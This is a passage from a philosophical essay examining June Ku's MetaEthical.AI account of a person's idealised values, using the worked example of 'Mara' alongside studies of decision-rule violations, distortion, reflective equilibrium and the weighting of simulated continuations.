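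This is close to Ku's definition, but Lewis chooses the ideal conditions himself, while Ku leaves the choice to the person. For example, Ku's procedure will give weight to what Mara feels when she imagines something vividly if she trusts those feelings, but not if she thinks that vivid images lead people into bad decisions.

### Scoring Mara's values

Suppose Mara could end up with any of three utility functions. On the Strict function, practising in the evening is always better than scrolling. On the Lenient function, it is better unless she's ill. On the Moody function, it is better only when she feels like practising.

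Her higher-order standard considers two features of each function and scores both out of 10. *Fit* is how well the function agrees with judgements that she keeps after calm thought, such as that she wastes her tired evenings and that nobody should practise with a fever. *Steadiness* is how little the function depends on her mood. At first she cares much more about steadiness:

score = 0.25 × fit + 0.75 × steadiness

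We can call this the steadiness-first standard, and compare it with an even standard that gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

| Utility function | Fit | Steadiness | Score on the steadiness-first standard | Score on the even standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 10 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| Lenient | 9 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Moody | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

By the steadiness-first standard, Mara ought to have the Strict function. But a standard is a way of deciding, so she can score standards too. For a standard, fit means agreement with her considered judgements about how to decide, and steadiness means how little its results vary with her mood. She gives the steadiness-first standard only 4 for fit, because she thinks that people who prize consistency above everything become rigid. Her neighbour is choosing between the same three utility functions and gives them the same scores, but he scores the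 standards differently.

| Who is scoring | Standard being scored | Fit | Steadiness | Score on the steadiness-first standard | Score on the even standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Steadiness-first | 4 | 9 | 7.75 | 6.5 |
| Mara | Even | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Neighbour | Steadiness-first | 7 | 8 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| Neighbour | Even | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Mara starts with the steadiness-first standard. Judged by that standard, the even standard scores higher, 8 to 7.75, so she switches to it. The even standard also scores higher when judged by itself, 8 to 6.5, so she has no reason to switch again, and the utility function she ought to have is now the Lenient one.

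The neighbour never settles on either the steadiness-first standard or the even standard, because whichever he uses, the other scores higher. Each time he switches standards, he also switches between the Strict and Lenient functions.

A compromise might end his cycle. Suppose he adopts a standard that gives fit a weight of one third, and he scores it 6⅓ for fit and 8⅓ for steadiness, a third of the way from the steadiness-first standard to the even one. All three standards then score 7⅔ by the compromise, so he has no reason to leave it, and he ends up with the Strict function. But if he thinks the compromise is makeshift and gives it only 4 for fit, its score falls below 7, lower than the other two, and he starts switching again.

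Even a person who settles may not have a unique answer. If Mara gave the even standard 7 for steadiness instead of 8, whichever of the two standards she used for scoring would score higher than the other, so she would keep the one she started with.

The numbers are invented, and Ku's account doesn't require human standards to take this form. She once hoped to do something similar, by extracting a person's criteria from the brain and applying them directly. According to her comments under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she came to think that brains are too messy for this. Her procedure instead combines many ways a person might develop. Someone like the neighbour would presumably contribute both the Strict and the Lenient function to the mixture, so a cycle needn't leave him without an answer.

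### Why listen to a higher-order desire?

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account on the grounds that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If Mara wants to scroll and also wants not to want to, it isn't clear why the second desire should take priority. Her wish to care about music may be shallower than her desire to scroll.

Watson proposes instead that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. If Mara judges that practising the piano is worthwhile, she will probably wish she wanted it more, but that wish follows from her judgement.

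Ku can accept most of this. She doesn't need the claim that a desire gains authority by having another desire as its object. For a functionalist, a state counts as one of Mara's standards because of what it does when she works out what to care about. If she often wishes she were more musical but the wish never affects how she weighs considerations, it isn't a standard. Ku says that conscious desires don't matter much on her view unless they are endorsed by "the standards we implicitly appeal to when reflecting". Mara's judgements about what is worth doing could be among those standards. (Whether the outcome should matter to Mara as she is now is a further question.)

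Some reasons for wanting a desire clearly shouldn't count. Suppose a billionaire offers Mara a million dollars to take a pill that would make her love polka. The money may give her an excellent reason to take the pill, but it gives her no reason to think polka deserves her love. Her first-order utility function already covers what she could do with the money. If the higher-order function covered it too, anyone rich enough could change what she ought to value by paying her. So Ku needs a higher-order function that ranks values on their merits and ignores side payments. Merits are harder to separate from side benefits when the benefit comes from the value itself. Loving the piano might make Mara happier, and many people would call that a good reason to love it.

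There also seems to be a regress, because if Mara's values have to pass her standards, her standards may have to pass further standards, and so on. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires, and that this commitment would extend to all the higher levels. Ku answers that we can assess a higher-order criterion only by other criteria or, if it applies to itself, by that same criterion. A brain can hold only a finite number of criteria, so the series has to stop or loop. Mara's series stopped when the even standard ranked first by its own measure.

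A standard can easily pass its own test, however. "Trust whatever the horoscope says" passes on any day when the horoscope advises people to trust horoscopes. This would be a serious problem for someone who believes in standards that are correct for everybody, but Ku mostly doesn't. She can still point out that people who read horoscopes have other standards too. For example, they want their predictions to come true, and horoscopes do badly at that. The horoscope rule would determine what someone ought to value only if the person still accepted it after applying all their other standards for thinking.

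A person's standards can conflict without any of them being a mistake. Mara might think she should stay loyal to what her family taught her, and also that she should keep only the values she could still respect after learning how she came by them. When a reader asked Ku whether a higher-order criterion could itself be a distortion, she replied that she wouldn't call it one, even if the person ends up rejecting it. She compares a rejected criterion to a consideration that counts for something but is outweighed by stronger ones.

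For this to work, Mara needs some way to weigh loyalty against self-knowledge. She may not have one, just as she had no way to compare the conservatory with staying near her mother. In that case, several utility functions would meet her standards, and none would rank above the rest.

### People who don't want to reconsider

Imagine that Mara's uncle belongs to a political movement whose members treat doubt as betrayal. One of his standards is never to reconsider the movement's values. If he applies this standard to itself, he will keep it, since reconsidering it would be a step towards reconsidering the values. Ku's definition then seems to imply that he ought to go on valuing whatever the movement values.

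It may matter why he refuses to reconsider. Perhaps he thinks that the founder was wise, or that people who start to doubt always end up miserable. These are claims about the world, and if they are false, his own standards no longer support his refusal. Most people who forbid themselves second thoughts can probably give a reason of this kind. But if he would keep the ban whatever he learned, nothing in his standards favours lifting it. Ku would then have to accept that he ought to keep his values. This is consistent with her view that norms don't bind all agents alike, but many people will see it as a good reason to reject that view.

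A commenter on a talk Ku gave in 2021 raised a more general version of the problem. He thought that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views underdetermined at best, and that their surroundings, especially the games they play for social status, fill much of the gap. He asked what her algorithm would do if many people were caught up in games that made them want to freeze their moral views.

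Ku agreed that people's moral views don't follow very well from correct reasoning about their fundamental norms. She treats that reasoning as one cause of the views, alongside biases such as those from status games. But she said this was no problem for her theory, because it follows only the paths on which people reason correctly.

This is a good reply when a person's norms settle the matter but status interferes. Mara's uncle may care about arguing honestly, yet repeat a slogan he would drop if his friends weren't listening. Taking away the audience reveals what he is committed to. The reply is weaker against the point about underdetermination. Suppose two views about eating meat fit Mara's standards equally well, and she holds one because her friends do. Without her friends' influence, her standards still favour neither view, so correct reasoning can't decide between them. Anything that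 does will be as accidental as her friends' influence was.

Status may also have shaped the standards. A boy who is praised for loyalty and mocked for changing his mind can grow into a man who sincerely reasons from loyalty. Ku's procedure starts from the person's present state, so it would treat loyalty as one of his own standards. She could discount it if his other standards counted against values acquired this way. Otherwise his upbringing has partly decided what he ought to value, which Ku's view allows.

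### Reflective equilibrium

Ku's unofficial guess is that people's standards direct them to bring their values closer to some form of reflective equilibrium.

The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, who argued in the 1950s that we justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and the inferences we accept until they agree. John Rawls applied it to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. Suppose Mara accepts the principle that an evening is well spent only if she makes progress at something. She also judges that an evening of silly phone games with her sick mother was well spent. She can't keep both. If she is more confident about the evening with her mother, she might amend the principle to allow for time with people she loves. If the amended principle conflicts with another judgement, she has to revise one of the two, and so on until her principles and judgements agree.

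Reflective equilibrium gives Ku another way to deal with the regress, because people use their principles and judgements to correct each other, so no level is final. It also explains how people can share a standard without sharing values. A reader worried that removing distortions would remove what makes people different. Ku replied that even a single norm can preserve a person's uniqueness if it takes their current state into account, and reflective equilibrium does this, since everyone starts from their own judgements.

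The drawback is that a person can start from terrible judgements. A bigot whose principles fit his prejudices has reached an equilibrium of a sort. Rawls and others therefore distinguished a *narrow* equilibrium, which a person reaches by making their existing views consistent, from a *wide* one, which also requires considering rival principles and the arguments for them. The wide version puts more pressure on the bigot to change his mind, but doesn't guarantee that he will.

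This applies only to people who care about coherence. If Mara isn't bothered when a friend points out that two of her preferences conflict, reflective equilibrium may not be her standard, and Ku's definition wouldn't impose it on her. We can test whether people care about coherence.

### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

Allais tried his gambles on Leonard Savage, one of the main architects of expected utility theory, at a meeting in Paris in 1952. Savage's choices violated his own theory. After thinking about it, he reversed one of them and concluded that he had corrected an error, because he accepted the principle that you should ignore tickets that pay the same whichever option you choose. Allais kept the original choices and rejected the principle. Each of them had made his principles and judgements agree, so reflective equilibrium alone can't determine which of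 them was right.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested how other people would respond. They gave 29 people choices like Allais's, showed each of them an argument for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. Violating Savage's principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the group was small, and nobody lost anything by being inconsistent because the choices were hypothetical.

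Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger experiment that comes closer to measuring higher-order preferences. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Mara picks the Bach from a pile of Bach, Chopin and Satie, this rule requires her to still pick it when the Satie isn't there. If someone selected a rule, the experimenters might later use it to make a choice for them, with real money at stake; otherwise, the person would make that choice themselves.

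To check that people weren't simply agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the case above. People selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to catch people breaking the rules. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Ku's idealisation would change nothing if people's first-order choices could never conflict with their higher-order standards in this way.

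Finally, each subject saw every conflict between the rules they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
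| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposites of the standard rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and treated the choice as the mistake. With the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule. One subject said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow the rule. This person apparently used the rule much as Ku imagines people using their standards.

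The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule that Allais's subjects break. Under this rule, if you choose one gamble over another, you should still do so after both are mixed with the same third gamble. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of the cases where the two conflicted, and they changed them to fit the opposite rule equally often. Many of those who changed their choices may have been deferring to whatever rule they were shown.

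The follow-up also included puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a test meant to measure how reflective someone's thinking is. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores dropped independence about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%). This is only a correlation, but it fits poorly with the expectation that better thinkers will converge on expected utility theory.

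Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time, accounting for repeated observations of the same people. They found only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite. They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the original results but with smaller effects.

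Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. For some rules, there may also have been too little data to find a difference. For example, people changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with a rule requiring them to make the same choice when they faced the same options again, but the opposite rule produced only seven conflicts for comparison.

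Other economists doubted that the original experiment gave people a fair chance to reject the rules. Offering absurd opposites may have made the standard rules look better, and nothing in the display showed why a sensible person might break them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore left out the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and lined up the gambles so that people could see what they might regret. For example, they offered these two gambles, which pay according to a random number from 1 to 100:

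| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. A rule called stochastic dominance therefore favours the first. But if you take it, there is a 20% chance that you'll get nothing and see that you could have had €30. Someone who dreads that more than they want the extra 4% chance of €9 has a reason to break the rule.

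With this design, support for the rules ranged from about 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues studied 237 people and four rules, and gave everyone a chance to revise everything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

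That figure probably overstates how many people had rejected a rule on reflection. Participants could count as breaking a rule intentionally by declining it at the start, breaking it, and then changing nothing, whereas they had to go back and change their choices to count as making a mistake. Some of those who changed nothing may have been bored. Others may have liked the rule but preferred to make their own choices, since they had only declined to let it choose for them. The original experiment was open to the opposite bias, because it let only people who had endorsed a rule revise their violations of it.

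The results still make it unlikely that everyone's standards require the kind of coherence decision theorists favour. Most people seem to want transitive choices, at least when nothing makes regret vivid, but many are content to violate independence even after seeing that they have done so. If Ku's procedure showed that Mara was one of them, it would give no reason to correct her Allais choices, and her rational utility function would have to allow them.

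It's less clear that these people had reached a stable view. In a later rerun of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 people and real payments, 60 people broke Savage's principle at first. After reading his argument, 32 of them changed their choices to comply. The other 87 complied at first, but 33 of them began to break the principle after reading Allais's argument. The number of violators only went from 60 to 61, but nearly half the group had changed sides, each after reading only the argument against their original choices. What Mara would value after thinking it over may likewise depend on which argument she hears last.

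## What makes a change of values a distortion?

Suppose Mara hears two arguments about how to spend her evenings and would side with whichever she heard last. Unless her own higher-order standards favour recent arguments, the order would change her values without giving her any reason to change them. Such a change would be a distortion by Ku's criterion because it wouldn't come from satisfying those standards.

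Ku needs this criterion because she works out what Mara would come to value by simulating ways Mara might develop. A simulated Mara has to hear the arguments in some order and think about them in some place, mood and company. No setting is neutral, and over years of simulated life even weak influences could give her quite different values. Ku calls freedom from distortion *agential identity*, by analogy with personal identity, which makes someone the same person over time. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, it helps ensure that the procedure reveals your own dispositions and not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

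A simulated Mara can keep her agential identity and still think badly. For example, she might daydream for ten years and never examine her values, which would leave them undistorted but not improved. Ku therefore separately assesses how well each continuation meets the person's standards, and uses agential identity only to correct for the side effects of simulating someone.

### Bias or taste?

A commenter objected in 2019 that "one person's bias may be another person's taste". The commenter worried that removing distortions would make people alike, because we normally think of distortions as pulling people away from a norm that is the same for everyone.

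Ku replied that she expects her definition to cover noise, biases and associations, but that they aren't part of it. No cause is a distortion in itself. Suppose Mara comes to love a Chopin nocturne because her late grandmother used to play it. If Mara thinks music deserves love only for how it sounds, the association with her grandmother is a distortion. If she thinks people should cherish whatever connects them to those they've lost, it is a good reason to love the piece. So Ku can agree with the commenter that what is a bias in one person can be a taste in another.

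The definition also protects people's existing quirks, because it concerns *changes* in values. Mara prefers Bach to Chopin and couldn't say why. She keeps that preference unless, by her own standards, she should drop it. If a simulated Mara lost it through boredom, the loss would be a distortion.

The account handles new tastes less well. If Mara moved into a flat above a jazz bar and slowly came to love jazz, none of her standards would have governed the change, so it would apparently count as a distortion. Ku could answer that Mara valued enjoyment all along and has only found a new source of it, or that she has a standard that allows new tastes. Either answer depends on how we interpret Mara.

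Ku's reply explains how to sort changes once we know a person's standards. Most of the remaining difficulty is in interpretation, because a bias can be hard to distinguish from a standard. Something counts as one of Mara's standards because of the part it plays in her reflection, but biases play a part in it too. Suppose she always gives extra weight to the last argument she heard. We would predict the same conclusions from her whether we called this a bias that interferes with her standards or counted it as one of them.

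An interpreter can avoid counting any change in Mara's values as a distortion by giving her standards that approve of every change she undergoes. This is the greedy reading of her evenings again, applied to her reflection. Compression counts against it if it needs a long list of special standards. Her reactions are evidence too. If she is annoyed to learn that the order of arguments affects her, and starts taking notes to counteract this, she probably doesn't have a standard that favours recent arguments. If she wouldn't mind, it's much less clear whether she has one.

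### Splitting a change in two

Even if we know Mara's standards, a single event can affect her values partly through those standards and partly in other ways. Ku wants to follow only the effects that come through correct reasoning. One way to reconstruct this precisely is *mediation analysis*, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes by which a cause produces it.

Suppose a piano practice app sends Mara notifications for a month, reminding her to practise. She discovers that she can learn a piece she had thought was too hard for her. Her standards favour activities in which effort brings results, so practising now rates higher by those standards. The notifications also come with a cheerful chime, which she starts to associate with the piano. Her liking for practice rises from 4 to 7 out of 10.

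To divide the increase between the new verdict and the chime, we need to know how much Mara would like practising if her verdict had changed but the chime had not affected her, and how much she would like it if the chime had affected her but her verdict had not changed. Nobody can observe either version of her, but Ku could compute both from her causal model of Mara's brain.

| Effect of the chime | Verdict of her standards | Liking, if the effects simply add up | Liking, if they reinforce each other |
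|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Old | 4 | 4 |
| Absent | New | 6 | 6 |
| Present | Old | 5 | 5 |
| Present | New | 7 | 9 |

If the effects add up, the new verdict alone raises her liking by 6 − 4 = 2 points, and the chime alone raises it by 5 − 4 = 1 point. Together they account for the whole 3-point increase, and the chime's 1 point is distortion. The app caused the other 2 points as well, but an outside influence isn't necessarily a distortion, and here the app gave her evidence that is relevant by her standards.

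The increase can't be divided this way if the causes interact. Perhaps the chime makes Mara dwell on how much she has improved, so that her liking reaches 9. The verdict alone adds 2 points and the chime alone adds 1, but the total increase is 5, so the remaining 2 points appear only when both are present. The distortion is 1 point if we credit those 2 points to her standards and 3 if we credit them to the chime. We could give each cause half, but nothing in Ku's definition supports that over any other split.

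The split also fails if the app changes the standards themselves. Mara had settled on the even standard, which weighs fit and steadiness equally. Suppose months of the app's praise for unbroken practice streaks make her care much more about steadiness. Her new standard ranks the Strict utility function above the Lenient one, which excuses her from practising when she's ill. If she then adopts the Strict function, the change in her standards accounts for the whole switch, so none of it counts as distortion in the calculation.

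Ku can apply the test one level higher by asking whether Mara's old standard supported the move to the new one. It didn't, so the move was a distortion. With her original scores, Mara would return to the even standard on her own, because both standards rank it first. But if each standard ranked itself first, the app's effect would last.

In that case, the result depends on when Ku's procedure starts. If it starts before Mara installs the app, adopting the steadiness-first standard is a distortion, but if it starts a year later, returning to her old standard is. Agential identity measures how far a person departs from her present self without the support of her own standards, not how her present self came about.

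### Addiction, sour grapes, schooling and parenthood

Addiction looks like an easy case of distortion. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a brain system that learns which cues accompany which rewards. They argue that repeated use of an addictive substance makes this system malfunction around cues associated with the substance. We should therefore, they say, judge what is good for an addict by choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance. On Ku's criterion, when the sight of a syringe makes someone value a drug more, the change is a distortion if their standards play no part in it.

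Frankfurt's willing addict, who would try to restore his craving if it faded, is a harder case. His craving may have begun with the same malfunction, but his standards now support it. Ku says that satisfying a person's standards must "govern" a change, which could mean that it started the change or that it keeps the change in place. The second reading seems better, because people come to many of their best values by accident. Mara may first listen to Bach because of a crush on a pianist and still admire the music when the crush is over. But on this reading, the addict's craving would not count as a distortion either.

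Preferences can also adapt to what people can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they're sour. Suppose the conservatory rejects Mara and she stops wanting to be a musician. If she stops because wanting it hurts, the change is a distortion. But if she believes people shouldn't set their hearts on what they can't have, her standards may have governed the change.

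Ku's criterion helps people who adapted long ago the least. A woman who grew up where girls couldn't study might have come to think that she shouldn't want to. If she later moved and seeing women study made her long to join them, that longing would count as a distortion unless her own standards supported it. They may well support it. If her elders told her that girls can't learn mathematics and she cares whether that's true, she has a reason to reconsider. If she doesn't care, the criterion preserves her upbringing's effect on what she thinks she should want.

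Education changes both values and standards. A teacher can show Mara the structure of a fugue, and she may come to love fugues because she already thought that music should reward close attention. A good teacher may also change her standards by changing what she listens for. Her earlier standards may not directly support the new ones, but they may support learning from someone who gives reasons and welcomes questions. That indirect support would help Ku distinguish education from indoctrination, at least for students who care about the difference.

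Mara could use a standard of this kind for parenthood too. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it's like until you've had it and it changes what you care about. Parents' love for a newborn depends a lot on hormones and closeness, and few people regard it as a distortion. Mara might decide in advance that she wants to love any child she has, however the love comes about. The process would then meet her standards, and the new values it produces wouldn't need to be assessed one by one.

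But if Mara has no view in advance, a continuation in which she has a child would score worse on agential identity than one in which she stays childless and changes little. The same goes for anyone who emigrates, falls in love or goes to war. A criterion meant to stop a simulated Mara from becoming a different person could therefore favour continuations in which hardly anything happens to her.

### Would the facts alone be enough?

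In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't require identifying a person's standards. A desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, his term for repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) reports that these facts come from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt called this reflection "value-free" because nobody tells you what to want.

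Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, explains the test with the desire to have children. The desire is irrational on this view if it wouldn't survive vividly picturing the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. (He adds that there is presumably something to say on the other side.)

Hubin thinks Brandt's test, which asks whether a desire would survive learning the facts, seems plausible because we confuse it with asking whether the desire should survive. Suppose a friend wants to buy shares in Megamotors, and you know that the price is about to crash. Her desire wouldn't survive the facts, and she shouldn't buy. But the reason she shouldn't buy is that she wants to make money and would lose it on the shares. She wanted the shares only to make money, so her desire for them should disappear when she learns the truth.

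Desires can disappear for worse reasons. Your wish to spend your life with someone might not survive knowing every thought that person has ever had. Hubin asks why that should count against living with them if you'll never know those thoughts. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose their appetite after repeatedly picturing where it comes from, but that would show only that they are squeamish. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

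Ku's criterion handles these examples better. If none of your standards condemns eating tripe, then losing your appetite for it through cognitive psychotherapy is a distortion. If you think people should eat only what they can bear to picture, the same loss is an improvement. Ku therefore gives a meaning to Hubin's "should", but she has to know your standards first, while Brandt would only have to see what you still wanted after the therapy.

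Hubin rejects the search for irrational desires of this kind. He imagines a woman who wants to turn on taps for its own sake, because she has so often enjoyed a cool drink after doing so. On his view, any such basic desire gives her some reason to act on it, as long as it can logically be satisfied. If she already has the desire when Ku's procedure starts, Ku's account partly agrees with Hubin's, since she keeps the desire until her standards require her to drop it. But if she would acquire it only during a simulation, Ku would treat it as a distortion, even though it would feel the same to her.

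### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Economists have a similar dispute, because they usually measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and said whether they would sell it for the same sums. The choosers' median valuation was $3.12, and the sellers' was $7.12. Having just been given a mug seems a bad reason to value it twice as highly, but either valuation could be the mistaken one.

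Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid the question of what people "truly" prefer. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If one person showed both mug valuations, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8, but neither the mug nor $5 would rank above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel would reduce such gaps by setting aside *suspect* choices, in which the person misperceived the options. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that aren't suspect. For example, Americans in London sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. We don't conclude from this that they wanted to be run over. The definition fits the pedestrians well but doesn't help with the mugs, since both groups of students understood what they were offered.

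We could instead ask the person which of their choices to trust. Bernheim and Rangel object that the answer is just another choice. Suppose Mara plans on Monday to practise on Tuesday, but scrolls when Tuesday comes. If we ask her on Sunday which decision should count, her answer will tend to favour Monday's, because on Sunday she is also at a distance from the temptation. Bernheim and Rangel think that treating such answers as decisive would be arbitrary, and that appealing to further choices about which choices to trust would never end. Ku gives higher-order standards special authority, so she has to reject this conclusion. She can say that a standard is more than a choice made at a distance from temptation, since it also affects how Mara weighs her choices when she reflects.

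Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack the broader practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen without errors in reasoning. They accept that some errors are obvious, such as paying more for the same gas or electricity because the tariffs are confusing. But they argue that economists generally assume a perfectly rational agent with coherent preferences is trapped inside each person's faulty psychology. They say nobody has explained how this inner agent works or why it would have a preference about everything.

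"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" describes Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory, attention and self-control, and all the available information. He knows exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. But those facts may not settle which is better all things considered, and he is as drawn as Joe to whatever is at the front. If he acts on that feeling, he hasn't made any mistake in reasoning. So removing Joe's errors may not reveal a preference between the foods that is independent of their position.

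Infante and colleagues apply the same argument to Allais's gambles. The experimenters state the probabilities, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance doesn't believe that it has some other chance. So Infante and colleagues object when some economists "correct" people's choices as if those people had misjudged the probabilities. They suggest *regularising* the data instead, which means adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a model without claiming to have found what people really wanted. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where that person truly lives.

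The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification was among those Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised, published a comment on their paper. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. Bernheim has written, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions. For Thoma (2020), the underlying challenge is how economists can measure the welfare of people with inconsistent choices without becoming paternalistic.

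A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural, which concerns how the person reasons. We can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that a hidden reasoner already has them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine the price of the mug, since a person could be coherent at $3.12 or at $7.12.

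Ku's proposal is less vulnerable to the critique than the economists' is. She looks for standards that operate in a person's brain, and she doesn't have to claim that a change of mind uncovers a preference that was already there. Savage reversed one of his Allais choices by imagining a third, simpler choice that he felt surer about. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it led to the uniquely correct answer. For Ku, it's enough that Savage's own standards governed the change.

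The cafeteria is a harder case for Ku. If Mara's standards don't rank cake against fruit, any preference she develops at the counter will come from the layout. Ku can call that preference a distortion, but every counter has some layout, and with the fruit in front Mara would develop the opposite preference in the same way. Agential identity gives no reason to trust one of these simulations over the other. Ku could include both and look for a compromise, but the result would depend on how many simulations had the cake in front.

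## How are a person's possible futures combined into one utility function?

To handle disagreements between simulations, the final specification in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* simulates every possible *continuation* of a person, meaning every way her decision algorithm could develop from its present state. It then combines the continuations' utility functions using a *social welfare function*, which is economists' term for a rule that turns the preferences of a group's members into one set of preferences for the group. Here the members are possible future Maras. A continuation gets more weight the better its decisions about what to value, the more of its agential identity it kept, and the more likely it is. Ku uses the same kind of rule again to combine the values of different people.

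Ku originally planned to extract a person's criteria and apply them directly, but she decided that brains were too messy for this and turned to simulations. Mara, for example, might care a lot about steadiness when she thinks about money and hardly at all when she thinks about friends, and she may never have applied it to music. Her brain would then contain no list of criteria to copy, but a simulated Mara could still think the question through and reach a conclusion.

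In the 2021 discussion under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku seemed to lean back towards her earlier approach. She criticised a rival proposal for simulating whole people, biases included, and thought it "much cleaner and more elegant" to understand a person's normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that. The two positions are compatible if she simulates continuations only to trace their reasoning and the weights remove every other influence.

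### Three futures for Mara

Suppose Mara has only three continuations. Studious Mara thinks hard about her values and comes to love practising. Settled Mara rarely thinks about them, stays much as she is now, and slightly prefers scrolling to practising. Converted Mara joins a community that disapproves of music, absorbs its distaste, and only then thinks as hard about her values as Studious Mara does.

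| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Practising compared with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 | +1 |
| Settled | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.2 |
| Converted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 | −1 |

Multiplying the three weights is an assumption, since Ku's summary lists them without a formula. Multiplication sensibly gives no influence to a continuation with no agential identity. If we added the weights instead, a future Mara with no agential identity could still have influence just by being likely.

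The weighted average is:

(0.144 × 1 + 0.225 × (−0.2) + 0.054 × (−1)) / (0.144 + 0.225 + 0.054) ≈ +0.11

So Mara ought to value practising slightly more than scrolling. If we leave out agential identity, the products become 0.18, 0.25 and 0.27, the average falls to −0.2, and she ought to prefer scrolling. The verdict therefore depends on how much of Converted Mara's change we count as distortion. It reverses if her agential identity is above about 0.37 instead of 0.2. People could easily disagree by that much about how much of a change comes from Mara's standards and how much from other causes.

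The weights also don't remove bad reasoning as thoroughly as Ku's 2021 comments suggest. Settled Mara scores only 0.5 for optimality, but she has 53% of the total weight because she is likely and hasn't changed much.

Weighting by likelihood solves one problem in the cafeteria example, where the result seemed to depend on how many simulations had the cake in front. If we divide a continuation into two that differ only in the colour of the tray, each gets part of the original likelihood, and the average stays the same. But weighting also makes what Mara ought to value depend on what is likely to happen to her. Suppose the community starts recruiting in her street, which doubles the likelihood of Converted Mara to 0.6 and reduces the other two in proportion. The average drops to −0.16, implying that Mara ought to stop preferring the piano because of recruiting that hasn't affected her yet,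 which is hard to believe.

Ku could fix the likelihoods without using Mara's actual surroundings. She would then need another way to decide how much each possible environment counts, and we've already seen that no setting is neutral.

### Combining rankings

The example uses numerical utilities, but the utility functions in Ku's prototype only ranked outcomes. With rankings alone, we could hold a weighted vote. Practising would get 0.144 from Studious Mara and scrolling would get a combined 0.279 from the other two continuations, so scrolling would win. The average favoured practising because Settled Mara only slightly prefers scrolling, and a vote doesn't count how strong a preference is.

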